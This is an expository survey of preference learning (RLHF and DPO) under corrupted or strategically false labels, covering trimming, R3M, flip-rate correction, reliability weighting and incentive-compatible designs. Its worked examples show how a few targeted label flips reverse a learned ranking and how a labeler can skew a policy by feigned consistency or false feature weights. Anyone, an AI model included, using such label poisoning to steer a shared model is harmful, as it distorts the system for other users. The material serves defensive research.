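# Corruption-robust and incentive-compatible preference learning

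## Learning from many people's preferences, and two ways labels go wrong

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's choices between its outputs. A person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training pushes the system towards the sort of answer that people pick. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the method is appealing because people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at defining it in writing. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in the introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts among the important tools for deploying recent machine-learning systems.

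The people who compare outputs are called labelers, and each recorded answer is a preference label. When many labelers contribute to one system, some labels will be false because labelers may be tired, misread the question, or have a reason to answer untruthfully. Corruption-robust methods limit the damage when a fixed share of the labels is wrong, no matter how they are wrong. Incentive-compatible methods leave labelers with little or nothing to gain from a false answer. The two approaches make different assumptions about where false labels come from, but both start from the same training procedure.

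### From comparisons to a policy

In RLHF, the developer collects comparisons, uses them to fit a reward model (a function that gives every output a number), and trains the system to produce outputs with high numbers. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose outputs.

The reward model has to turn choices into numbers, and for this most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It ties the chance that a labeler prefers output A to output B to the difference between their rewards:

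$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

With equal rewards, the labeler picks A in 50 of 100 comparisons. If A's reward is higher by 1, the labeler picks A in about 73, and if it is higher by 3, in about 95. The developer uses this relationship to estimate rewards from labels. If a labeler chose A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the reward gap that makes this result most probable is ln(73/27), or about 1. With many outputs, the developer looks for the set of rewards that makes the observed labels most probable, called the maximum-likelihood fit.

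Nobody can collect comparisons of every possible answer, so the reward model has to extend to answers that no labeler has seen. Theorists usually assume that it does this through a vector of features φ(A) that describes output A, and that the reward is a weighted sum of those features, r(A) = θ·φ(A). The weight vector θ, called the reward parameter, describes what one labeler wants. Halpern and colleagues explain that this matches one way developers build reward models, which is to freeze a pretrained language model and train only a final layer on top of it. Developers often train the layers underneath as well, and Halpern and colleagues call the linear version an analytically convenient special case. Most of the theorems about false labels assume the linear version.

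In the last step the developer maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies the starting model's probability of each output by e^(βr), up to rescaling, where r is the output's reward and a larger β means a weaker penalty. If output A's reward is 1 higher than output B's, the odds of A over B are multiplied by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 148 at β = 5. A small error in the reward model can therefore change the system's behaviour a lot. Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons in one step, but DPO relies on the same Bradley–Terry formula and the same labels.

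### Many labelers, one policy

Standard RLHF pools everyone's labels and fits one reward function. In effect, it treats labelers as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. This is reasonable when labelers judge whether a piece of code runs, but much less so when they want different things.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead give each of k labelers a reward parameter of their own. Write J_i(π) for the average reward that labeler i gets from policy π. Social welfare is then the average over labelers, and the suboptimality of a policy is the welfare of the best policy minus its own:

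$$W(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J_i(\pi), \qquad \text{SubOpt}(\pi) = W(\pi^*) - W(\pi)$$

Suppose there are three labelers and two outputs, A and B. For two of the labelers, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. For the third, A is worth 0 and B is worth 3. Always producing A gives welfare of 2/3, and always producing B gives 1. The best policy therefore produces B, although two of the three labelers prefer A, and always producing A has a suboptimality of 1/3.

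Pooling gets this case wrong. If each labeler makes 100 comparisons, the first two pick A about 73 times each and the third about 5 times, so A gets about 151 of the 300 choices and the pooled fit puts A very slightly ahead. The logistic curve flattens as gaps grow, so a preference three times as strong shifts the labels by only about twice as much. Halpern and colleagues show more generally that, under the Bradley–Terry model, two populations can produce identical pooled win rates yet differ in which output has the higher welfare. A learner that fits each labeler separately avoids the problem here, because it recovers the gaps 1, 1 and −3 and averages them.

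With separate fitting, though, the only evidence of how strongly a labeler feels is how consistently they answer, so someone who picks B 95 times in 100 has three times the influence of someone who picks A 73 times in 100. A labeler can therefore exaggerate by faking consistency, which keeps the direction of their true preference but overstates its strength.

Maximising the average of people's rewards is one of several possible objectives. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) defends weighted sums of individual rewards with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If society's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then its objective must be such a sum. The theorem does not determine the weights, and people who care about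 equality reject its conclusion. For example, an average rates an answer worth 2 to everyone the same as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Work on false labels mostly uses the unweighted average.

### Two accounts of a false label

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) models false labels as the work of an adversary. The attacker reads the whole dataset of N comparisons and then rewrites up to εN of them at will, where ε is the corruption fraction. The attacker may change the labels, the descriptions of the outputs, or both. Mandal and colleagues intend this to cover both malicious manipulation and ordinary human noise, and their model does not include a motive. They also assume a single true reward behind the clean labels, which is the case above in which all labelers share one reward parameter, so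 they measure suboptimality as the shortfall under that reward.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider a narrower attacker who can only flip labels, at most K of them. Their motivating example is an attacker who wants to steer training towards a chosen policy, but they treat this as a special case and prove their bounds for every possible set of K flips. They also measure robustness differently, by how far training drifts from the result that the unflipped labels would have given. If the clean labels would have led to a poor policy, a small drift still leaves a poor policy.

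In the other account, each labeler cares about the final policy and reports whatever does most to bring about one they want. A strategic misreport is a false label given for this reason. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that labeler i has a true reward parameter θ_i* but may answer as though it were some other vector, in which case the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula for that false vector. They rule out a model in which a labeler first draws honest answers and then flips some, because it would mix manipulation with the correction of chance errors. Under their model, a liar's labels look exactly like the honest labels of someone with different preferences, so no statistical test can detect the lie from those labels alone.

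Strategic labeling requires a labeler to have a stake in the policy and some idea of how the learner uses the labels. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), annotators become strategic agents "once they understand the aggregation rule". A contractor who never uses the finished system has little reason to distort an answer to influence its policy, though *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists ideological motives and inattention among the things that shape labels. Users of a shared assistant who know that their ratings will change it fit the strategic model much better.

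Written side by side, the two guarantees are these. A learner is corruption-robust if

$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi(D')) \le f(\varepsilon) \quad \text{for every } D' \text{ that differs from the clean data in at most } \varepsilon N \text{ records.}$$

A learner is strategyproof, up to an incentive slack η, if

$$J_i(\hat\pi(\text{truth}_i, D_{-i})) \;\ge\; J_i(\hat\pi(\text{lie}_i, D_{-i})) - \eta \quad \text{for every labeler } i,\ \text{every lie and every } D_{-i}.$$

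Here $\hat\pi(D)$ is the policy the learner produces from data D, and $D_{-i}$ is the other labelers' reports. Both lines omit the role of chance. The robust bound holds with high probability given enough data, and the strategyproof bound compares averages over the randomness in the labels. When η = 0, telling the truth is at least as good for a labeler as any lie, whatever the others do. Economists call this dominant-strategy incentive compatibility.

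Corruption-robustness bounds the learner's loss. The function f describes how fast that loss grows with ε, and f depends on coverage, which is how well the labeled comparisons inform the learner about the policies it might choose. Mandal and colleagues prove bounds that grow almost in proportion to ε when coverage is uniformly good, and like √ε or the fourth root of ε under weaker conditions. Strategyproofness bounds the labeler's gain from lying, but not the learner's loss. A learner that ignores all labels and always returns the same policy is strategyproof, because no lie can change the result, but that policy may be terrible.

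The two guarantees also rest on different assumptions. Corruption-robustness assumes that a true reward generated the clean labels and that the number of bad labels is capped. The learner must usually know the cap in advance; the algorithm of Mandal and colleagues takes ε as an input, and that of Yang and colleagues takes K. The bound no longer holds if the number of bad labels exceeds the cap. Strategyproofness needs no cap, because it holds for each labeler even if all the others lie. It does assume that labelers know their preferences and act on them, and that those preferences stay the same. The last assumption is doubtful. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from the lecture series that accompanies Lambert's book, notes that real preferences drift during and after labeling and depend on framing. If a labeler's preferences change, there may be no single truthful report for the guarantee to protect.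 Changing preferences are also a problem for corruption-robustness, which assumes a stable reward behind the clean labels.

In the strategic account, honesty also means only that labelers report their true preferences. A labeler who wants a harmful policy and labels accordingly is honest in this sense, and strategyproofness does not stop that person from influencing the policy.

The slack η is measured in units of utility, so a reported value means little without knowing the most a labeler could gain. In *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015), every person's utility runs from 0 to 1. A slack of 0 is full strategyproofness, and a slack of 1 excludes nothing, since nobody can gain more than 1. Without a bound on utilities, no finite slack could hold for everyone under a rule that takes only rankings as input, unless no lie gained anything. If some lie gains one person 0.01, a person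 with the same ranking and utilities a thousand times larger gains 10 from the same lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues set a bound by capping the length of every reward parameter.

### Between random error and worst-case attack

Hossain and Shah (2020), in *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression*, distinguish random noise, adversarial noise and strategic noise, which comes from strategic misreporting. They regard random noise as too benign a model and adversarial noise as too pessimistic, and they place strategic noise between them.

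Random error is comparatively mild under the Bradley–Terry model. If half the labels from the labeler who picks A in 73 of 100 comparisons are replaced with coin flips, A still wins about 62 times. The fitted gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.47, but A stays ahead, and more data makes the order clearer. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tests the same effect on a reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and trained on a public dataset of human judgments. On RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, accuracy was 84% with the original labels, 80% with a quarter of them randomised and 76% with half. It fell to 53%, close to guessing, only when every label was random. These results cover one model and one dataset, but they are consistent with the calculation above.

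An adversary can reverse the ranking by changing far fewer labels. Flipping 24 of the 73 labels that favour A leaves A with 49 wins in 100, and if no other comparison bears on the pair, the fit ranks B first. Because ε limits only the corrupted share of the whole dataset, the adversary can use all its flips on one pair. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, 24 flips correspond to ε = 0.0024.

Like an adversary, a strategic labeler chooses reports to influence the result, but does so to reach a particular value. Hossain and Shah study people who each report a number and want the fitted value to be close to their own true one. Their motivating case is the clothing retailer Zara, which predicted demand at each store partly from the store's own reports and then shared out scarce stock. In the simplest version of their setting, the learner averages the reports, which must lie between 0 and 1. Suppose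 nine people have a true value of 1 and the tenth has a true value of 0.95. If everyone reports honestly, the average is 0.995. If the tenth person reports 0.5 instead, the average is exactly 0.95, so that person has no reason to lower it further. An adversary in the same position would report 0 and lower the average to 0.9.

The strategic liar does less harm than the adversary, but still makes the total squared error across the ten people ten times what honest reports would have given. Hossain and Shah prove that, for a broad family of fitting rules that includes the average, a single strategic person among n can in the worst case multiply the error by a factor that grows in proportion to n.

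Their ordering ranks false reports by how harmful they are but does not determine how many there will be. An adversary with an ε of 0.05 controls one label in twenty. Strategic labelers have no such limit, because they may all have the same incentive to misreport. A robust bound proved for an ε of 0.05 does not apply if half of the labelers distort their answers.

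## Learning a reward when a fraction of the labels is corrupted

The maximum-likelihood fit is easy to attack because the labels that fit it worst influence it most. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each label pulls on the fitted reward gap with a strength equal to the probability that the fit gives to the opposite answer. If the fit gives A a 95% chance of beating B, a label for A pulls the gap up with strength 0.05 and a label for B pulls it down with strength 0.95. A flipped label usually contradicts the fit, so it usually has more influence than an uncorrupted one. Most robust methods therefore drop, down-weight or reverse the labels that contradict the fit.

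### Trimming the labels that fit worst

Mandal and colleagues drop them. Their estimate is the reward parameter that best explains the best-fitting 1−ε of the N comparisons:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \max_{S:\,|S| = (1-\varepsilon)N}\ \sum_{n \in S} \log P_\theta(\text{label}_n)$$

Searching every possible subset S is infeasible, so Mandal and colleagues alternate between two easy steps. Given a current θ, the learner ranks the comparisons by how probable θ makes their labels and keeps the top 1−ε fraction. It then refits θ to the comparisons it kept, ranks the full set again, and stops once a round improves the log-likelihood by less than ε². The procedure can settle on a solution that is not the best overall, but they prove that it is good enough for their bounds. An attacker who also changes the outputs' features could defeat this procedure with extreme values. To prevent that,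 the learner first uses a separate part of the data to estimate how the features normally vary, rescales them, and filters out records that do not fit the pattern.

Suppose labelers compare one pair of outputs, A and B, 100 times. Honest labels favor A by 73 to 27, which gives a fitted reward gap of 0.99. An attacker flips ten labels from A to B, so the split becomes 63 to 37 and the gap falls to 0.53. A trimming learner with ε = 0.1 then drops the ten labels that fit worst. These are all labels for B, because A is still ahead, so the split becomes 63 to 27 and the gap rises to 0.85, which undoes about two thirds of the damage.

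The learner has no information about whether an attack occurred, so it also drops ten labels from clean data. That turns 73 to 27 into 73 to 17, a gap of 1.46. Trimming therefore adds an error of 0.46 when there is no attack and removes an error of 0.32 when there is one. Trimming also magnifies any push towards the side that is already ahead, which helps a labeler who exaggerates. It backfires if the attacker can flip enough labels to change which side leads. Here, 24 flips produce a near-tie of 49 to 51, and a learner that trims 24 labels then removes them all from A's side, leaving 25 to 51, a clear win for B.

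In this toy example, every label concerns the same pair, so all the labels for B fit equally badly and the learner cannot tell a flipped label from an uncorrupted one. In a real dataset, a single θ has to fit thousands of different pairs, so a flipped label on one pair may conflict with what the other pairs imply about θ. How much this helps the learner identify flipped labels depends on coverage.

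### From the reward estimate to a policy

The strongest condition that Mandal and colleagues consider is uniform coverage, which requires the compared outputs to differ in every direction of the feature space. For example, if one feature is length and every answer in the data has the same length, the labels carry no information about the weight on length, and the condition fails. When uniform coverage holds, the trimmed estimate is close to the true reward parameter. The learner can then plan directly with that estimate, using a planning algorithm that also tolerates corrupted records.

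Without uniform coverage, the estimate may be badly wrong about length while fitting the labels well. The learner therefore keeps a confidence set Θ, which contains every θ whose average log-likelihood on the data falls short of the trimmed estimate's by no more than a tolerance ζ. Here ζ is 6εH√d plus a term that shrinks as data accumulates, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps in an output (1 for a single chat answer). It then chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set:

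$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\theta \in \Theta}\ \big[\,J_\theta(\pi) - J_\theta(\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\big]$$

J_θ(π) is the average reward of policy π if θ is the true parameter, and π_ref is a fixed reference policy. The learner must measure advantage over a reference because comparisons give information only about differences in reward. If one θ in the set rewards longer answers and another penalises them equally, any policy that changes the length loses reward on length under one of the two. The policy with the best worst-case advantage therefore keeps the reference policy's length and improves accuracy and politeness, which the data covers.

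This approach needs only a bounded relative condition number. This means that, in each direction of the feature space, the best policy's outputs must not differ from those in the data by vastly more than the compared outputs differ from one another. The dataset with one answer length meets this condition if the best policy also writes answers of that length.

To find the worst-case policy, the learner repeatedly moves θ within the set in the direction that most reduces the advantage of the best policy for the current θ. This requires the slope of the best achievable reward as θ changes. The planner that Mandal and colleagues took from earlier work returns only the value, so they estimate the slope by making small random changes to θ. This turns errors in the value into larger errors in the answer. For a better bound, they built a planner that also returns the average features of its policy,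 which give the slope. That planner requires a bounded generalized coverage ratio, which means the data must determine the average feature vector of the best policy. This condition replaces the bound on the relative condition number during planning, but the learner still needs that bound to estimate rewards. Mandal and colleagues note that neither condition is simply weaker than the other.

The table shows how each bound depends on ε and d for one-step outputs, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The last three columns give only the factor that depends on ε (for the relative condition number alone, the factor that dominates when ε is small).

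| Condition on the data | Bound on suboptimality | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage, with variation ξ in the worst-covered direction | (√d/ξ) · ε · exp(√ln(1/ε)) | 0.28 | 0.086 | 0.002 |
| Relative condition number, plus generalized coverage ratio ν | ν · d^1.5 · √ε | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Relative condition number alone | d · √ε + d^0.75 · ε^0.25 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

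The bound under uniform coverage is nearly proportional to ε only when ε is tiny. At 5% corruption, its ε factor is larger than √ε. The dependence on the number of features, d, is a bigger problem. The theorem requires ξ to be at least 5ε, but ξ cannot exceed 4/d if feature vectors have length at most 1, because two such vectors differ by at most 2 and the squared difference of at most 4 is spread over d directions. With 1,000 features, the theorem therefore covers an ε of at most 0.0008, or eight labels in 10,000.

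The confidence set has a similar limit. Once 6εH√d exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, the set always includes θ = 0, the hypothesis that all outputs are equally good. For one-step outputs with 1,000 features, this happens when ε exceeds about 0.004. Under θ = 0 no policy beats the reference policy, so the method can no longer guarantee any improvement over it. The theorems therefore do not cover a dataset with 1,000 features and 5% false labels, though worst-case proofs often use loose constants and a developer could try a smaller ζ.

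Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid world, and describe a test on fine-tuning language models as interesting but challenging. The evidence from language models comes from other methods, which have either weaker guarantees or no guarantees for the setting in which they were tested.

### Correcting labels instead of dropping them

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, proposed an early method of this kind, called R3M. It keeps every label but caps its influence. For each comparison i, let gap_i be the reward of the chosen output minus the reward of the rejected one. R3M adds a correction δ_i to the gap, so the probability of the recorded label becomes σ(gap_i + δ_i), where σ is the logistic function. A large positive δ_i can explain a label that contradicts the rewards. Since the learner could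 explain every label this way and learn nothing, R3M charges a penalty of λ|δ_i| for each correction. The best correction is then

$$\delta_i = \max\{\ln(1/\lambda - 1) - \text{gap}_i,\ 0\}$$

With λ = 1/2 the logarithm is 0, so a label gets a correction exactly when the fitted rewards rank the pair the opposite way. The correction cancels the reward gap, so the gradient of that label's loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 1/2 however badly the label fits. A smaller λ lowers this cap on the gradient and applies it to more labels.

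Bukharin and colleagues call the corrupted labels sparse outliers, and their theorem depends on that sparsity. With a finite number m of prompt–answer pairs, the squared error of the learned rewards is at most a constant times (4s + C₀m)/n, where s is the number of corrupted labels, n is the number of comparisons and C₀ is another constant. If s is no larger than m, the error shrinks as fast as it would with clean data. But if a fixed fraction ε of the labels is corrupted, 4s/n equals 4ε, and collecting more labels doesn't reduce this part of the bound.

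Another approach corrects the loss that DPO minimises, using a known flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues introduced a version called rDPO in 2024. Suppose that chance flips each label with probability ρ, whichever output the labeler chose. Write ℓ(y) for the loss on the recorded label and ℓ(−y) for the loss on its opposite. The corrected loss is

$$\tilde\ell(y) = \frac{(1-\rho)\,\ell(y) - \rho\,\ell(-y)}{1 - 2\rho}$$

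Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the original label. With a flip rate of ρ = 0.1, an honest split of 73 to 27 becomes 68.4 to 31.6 on average, and the correction recovers 73 by subtracting 10 and dividing by 0.8. The correction treats every comparison alike, as Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) point out in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, so it cannot identify which labels are wrong. It also assumes that every label is equally likely to be flipped, which is false if an attacker's flips all go one way.

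Applied to the 100 labels above, whose honest gap is 0.99, the methods give these fitted gaps:

| Method | Clean labels (73 to 27) | Ten labels flipped (63 to 37) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fit | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Flip-rate correction, ρ = 0.1 | 1.31 | 0.67 |
| Trimming ten labels | 1.46 | 0.85 |
| R3M, λ = 1/2 | 1.48 | 0.88 |

All three corrections assume that some of the 27 labels for B are errors. On clean data, where none are, they overstate the preference for A, and the methods that undo more of the attack overstate it more.

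*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) moves the fit the other way. The method draws a band around the estimated probability that people prefer A and trains against the least favourable probability in the band. With an estimate of 73% and a band from 64% to 82%, the fit ends up at 64%, the edge nearer to a tie, with a gap of 0.58. This stops the policy from committing strongly to a weak preference, but it does not undo the effect of an attack. On the flipped labels, a band of the same radius gives a gap of only 0.13. The method also needs an estimated probability for each pair. If a dataset has one label per pair, the band shrinks to zero width and the method reduces to ordinary DPO, unless the developer first softens the labels.

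A system may also flip labels at a known rate on purpose. To protect labelers' privacy, it can flip each answer at random before anyone sees it and correct for the flips afterwards. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) study privacy and corruption together. In the example with 100 labels, the damage depends on whether the attacker acts before or after the random flips. Suppose the system flips each label with probability 1/4, so that the correction divides by 1/2. If the attacker changes ten labels before the flips, the learner recovers 63 to 37 on average. If the attacker changes them afterwards, the correction doubles the damage and the learner recovers 53 to 47 on average.

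### Experiments with flipped labels

Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on three simulated robots, Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah, generating labels from the known true reward and corrupting them in several ways. They measured the return of the trained robot as a share of the return from training on the true reward, over ten random seeds. When labels were noisiest on pairs of similar quality, R3M raised this share from 0.67 to 0.85 on Ant and from 0.41 to 0.65 on Hopper, at a medium noise level. Another test flipped the labels of the clearest pairs, where an error does the most harm. With 6.25% of the labels flipped, standard training reached 0.94 on HalfCheetah and R3M reached 0.90, the only case in which R3M did worse. With about a quarter flipped, the highest level tested, both performed poorly, though R3M reached 0.21 and standard training only 0.09.

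Bukharin and colleagues also applied R3M to DPO on Llama 2 7B, using existing human labels with no added errors. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the trained models' answers to 800 test prompts with those of the starting model. On dialogue, R3M won 64% of comparisons and plain DPO won 60%. On summarisation, R3M won 62% and plain DPO won 58%, while filtering out doubtful labels and training again won 63% but took twice the computation. Chance moves a win rate on 800 prompts by a point or two, so the gains are modest. R3M gave a non-zero correction to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarisation labels, and those labels matched Claude's judgments less often than the rest did. They take this as a sign that the datasets contain errors.

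Luo and colleagues go further than R3M by letting the learner reverse a label. Each comparison gets a reliability weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means the label is taken as correct, 1/2 means it is ignored, and 0 means it is reversed. The learner alternates between updating the policy and updating the weights, under a penalty that keeps a weight at exactly 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. For a simplified linear model, they prove that this procedure recovers the direction of the reward parameter even when a fixed fraction of the labels is flipped, provided the starting fit already points roughly the right way.

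The paper also proves a limit on any such method, which holds even if the learner knows the true rewards exactly. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, the best possible rule for detecting a flip from one label is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|gap|). This is 27% at a gap of 1 and about 5% at a gap of 3. Identifying every flip among n comparisons requires gaps on the order of ln n, which is about 9 for 10,000 comparisons. At such a gap, an honest labeler picks the worse output about once in 10,000 times. So the learner can catch false labels when one output is clearly better, but on close calls it can't reliably tell them from honest ones.

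In simulations with known label flips at rates from 10% to 40%, reliability weighting gave an average relative error of 0.381 in the reward parameter, against 0.632 for plain DPO, 0.406 for rDPO and 0.410 for a trimmed fit. A fit given every correct label had an error of 0.162, so the robust methods were much closer to one another than to that fit. Trimming also did well when flips occurred only on clear cases, finding 94% of the flips and wrongly flagging 0.4% of the clean labels. Reliability weighting found 95% and wrongly flagged 0.8%.

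Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 comparisons, flipping up to 30% of the labels at random. A separate reward model compared the answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with plain DPO on clean labels, so a win rate of 50% means the two models did equally well. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three seeds. PLC-DPO, a method by Cho and colleagues (2026), mixes each label with its reverse in proportions that depend on how strongly the model's predictions support the label.

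| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability weighting | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Both PLC-DPO and reliability weighting stayed above 50% throughout, but it is unclear whether they did so by finding the false labels. PLC-DPO did as well as reliability weighting, even though it spread its corrections evenly across flipped and correct pairs while reliability weighting targeted the flipped pairs much better. Even reliability weighting caught only about 30% of the flips, and at least half of the labels it flagged were correct. Both methods also beat plain DPO when no labels were flipped. Much of the gain plausibly comes from making the training less sensitive to any single label. The theorems do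 not settle this, because Luo and colleagues state that the settings they used for the language model fall outside them. The flips were also random, so the experiment does not test an attacker who chooses which labels to change.

### Labels that arrive during learning

All of these methods work on a finished dataset. In Ni and Lai (2026), *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, the learner instead collects labels as it goes. In each of K rounds, it tries a policy, and a labeler compares the result with a fixed reference. An adversary sees each honest label and can flip at most C of them in total. The learner gives less weight to comparisons in directions of the feature space where it has little data, because a flip does the most harm there. It sets the weight before the label arrives, so the current flip cannot affect it.

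Their objective is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, rather than over all of them. The total shortfall over K rounds, called regret, is bounded by

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha}\right)$$

where κ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible gaps and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Divided by K, the first term vanishes as rounds accumulate, while the second becomes d/(κα) times the fraction of flipped labels. So the lasting loss per round is proportional to the corruption fraction, and no condition on the coverage of an existing dataset is needed because the learner gathers its own data. Caring about rare bad outcomes makes corruption more expensive. With α = 0.1 the corruption term is ten times what it would be for the ordinary average, while the first term is only about three times as large.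 In experiments with four kinds of attack, the weighted learner had lower regret than an unweighted robust one.

### What counts as corrupted when honest labelers disagree

Except for some work on games, these guarantees assume that a single true reward produces the honest labels. Under that assumption, a 73 to 27 split means that everyone slightly prefers A and answers with some noise. But the same split could come from 73 people who firmly prefer A and 27 who firmly prefer B, and trimming ten labels would then remove ten people's honest opinions rather than noise. Similarly, the 10.8% of summarisation labels that R3M corrected may be mistakes, or they may come from labelers who wanted something different from a summary. Claude's disagreement with those labels doesn't show which, because Claude's judgments also reflect particular preferences.

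Whether the trimmed labels are corrupt or sincere can change which policy is best. Suppose ten labelers each compare A and B 100 times. Nine of them value A at 1 more than B. The tenth needs B, say because A is unreadable with a screen reader, and values it at 12 more than A. The nine pick A 657 times out of 900 and the tenth picks B every time, so the pooled labels split 657 to 343. A learner with ε = 0.1 trims 100 labels for B, leaving 657 to 243 and an estimated reward gap of 0.99, the same as if the tenth labeler had never taken part. This is the right result if the tenth labeler is an attacker. If the labeler is sincere, trimming has discarded the preferences of the person with the most at stake, and the learner picks A although B has the higher average welfare, 1.2 against 0.9.

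More data would not help the learner tell these two situations apart. Kim and colleagues make a related point about noise, arguing that more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and answers but not about human preferences.

One option is to give each labeler their own reward parameter and count a label as corrupted only if it did not come from that parameter. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, AISTATS 2026) comes closest to this. Each record in its data holds a separate preference label for every agent in a game, and an adversary may corrupt a fraction ε of the records. The paper gives algorithms for finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. It proves that the gain from deviating is nearly proportional to ε under uniform coverage, and grows like √ε when the data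 covers only an equilibrium and one agent's departures from it. The algorithms for both settings are too slow to run in practice, and a faster one reaches √ε only for a looser kind of equilibrium. This model does not treat disagreement as corruption, but it also lets each agent act on its own behalf. A shared assistant has one policy for everyone, so somebody still has to decide how to weigh the labelers against one another.

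When each labeler has a separate reward parameter, a cap of ε on the fraction of corrupted labels does not guarantee that the learner can recover every labeler's reward. Suppose twenty labelers contribute equally and ε is 0.05. The adversary can then replace every label from one person. Trimming cannot recover that person's reward, because none of their honest labels are left. The learner can limit the damage only by limiting how much any one labeler counts.

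## How a labeler gains by misreporting comparisons

A labeler who can only answer "A" or "B" cannot say how strongly they prefer one, but can still exaggerate by answering more consistently than their real preferences warrant or by pretending to care about something else.

### Answering with false certainty

A labeler who values A at 1 more than B would honestly pick A about 73 times in 100. If they pick A 95 times instead, the fitted gap is ln(95/5) = ln 19, or about 2.9.

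This is enough to change the outcome in the earlier example, where three labelers have true gaps of 1, 1 and −3 and the average favors B. If labeler 1 picks A 95 times in 100, the gaps become 2.9, 1 and −3, so the average turns positive and the learner produces A. Labeler 1's reward rises from 0 to 1, while average welfare falls from 1 to 2/3. Picking A 89 times in 100 would also have been enough, since the average is positive whenever labeler 1's reported gap is above 2.

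Labeler 3 can exaggerate too. Picking B 99 times in 100 gives a gap of 4.6 and makes B win again. A labeler who gives the same answer every time has no finite fitted gap, so the developer has to impose a cap. If all three labelers do this, every gap sits at the cap and the average reduces to a majority vote, which A wins two to one. The labels then contain no information about strength of preference, which is what fitting each labeler separately was meant to capture.

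Overstating strength is also safe for the labeler, who doesn't need to know what anyone else reports. Suppose the learner picks the output x that maximises s·u(x) + R(x), where u is the labeler's true reward, s is the factor by which they overstate it, and R is the sum of everyone else's reported rewards. If raising s from 1 to 3 changes the choice from x to y, then

$$u(x) + R(x) \ge u(y) + R(y) \quad\text{and}\quad 3u(y) + R(y) \ge 3u(x) + R(x).$$

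Adding the two inequalities gives u(y) ≥ u(x). The change can only help the person who exaggerated.

It is debatable whether this is lying. In the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, a labeler who always picks the output they slightly prefer is misreporting, although no single answer is false. If the 27 honest answers for B were lapses in attention, a labeler could exaggerate their preference by paying closer attention.

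### Claiming to care about another feature

A cap on the length of the reward parameter limits how much a labeler can overstate their certainty, but they can still lie about which features matter. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this with two labelers and two features, called detail and plain language here. Labeler 1 cares only about detail, so their true parameter is (1, 0), and labeler 2 cares only about plain language, so theirs is (0, 1). Output a scores (1/2, 1/2) on the two features and output b scores (3/4, 0). Labeler 1 pretends to dislike plain language and reports (1, −1).

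| Output | Labeler 1's true reward | Labeler 2's true reward | True average | Labeler 1's reported reward | Average the learner computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| b | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/4 | 3/8 |

The learner produces a when the reports are honest and b after the lie. Labeler 1's reward therefore rises from 1/2 to 3/4, labeler 2's falls from 1/2 to 0, and their true average reward falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

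When lying, labeler 1 picks b over a about 68 times in 100, compared with 56 if they were honest. To keep their labels consistent with the lie, they must also misreport other comparisons. For example, if two outputs are equally detailed but one scores 1/2 higher on plain language, an honest labeler 1 would pick at random, but the lying one picks the less plain output about 62 times in 100.

A strict cap on length would rule out the false parameter (1, −1), which is longer than the true one, but labeler 1 could still report (0.45, −0.89), which has length 1, the same as the truth. That report puts b ahead of a by 0.56, which outweighs the 0.5 by which labeler 2 honestly puts a ahead. An honest report from labeler 1 puts b ahead by only 0.25.

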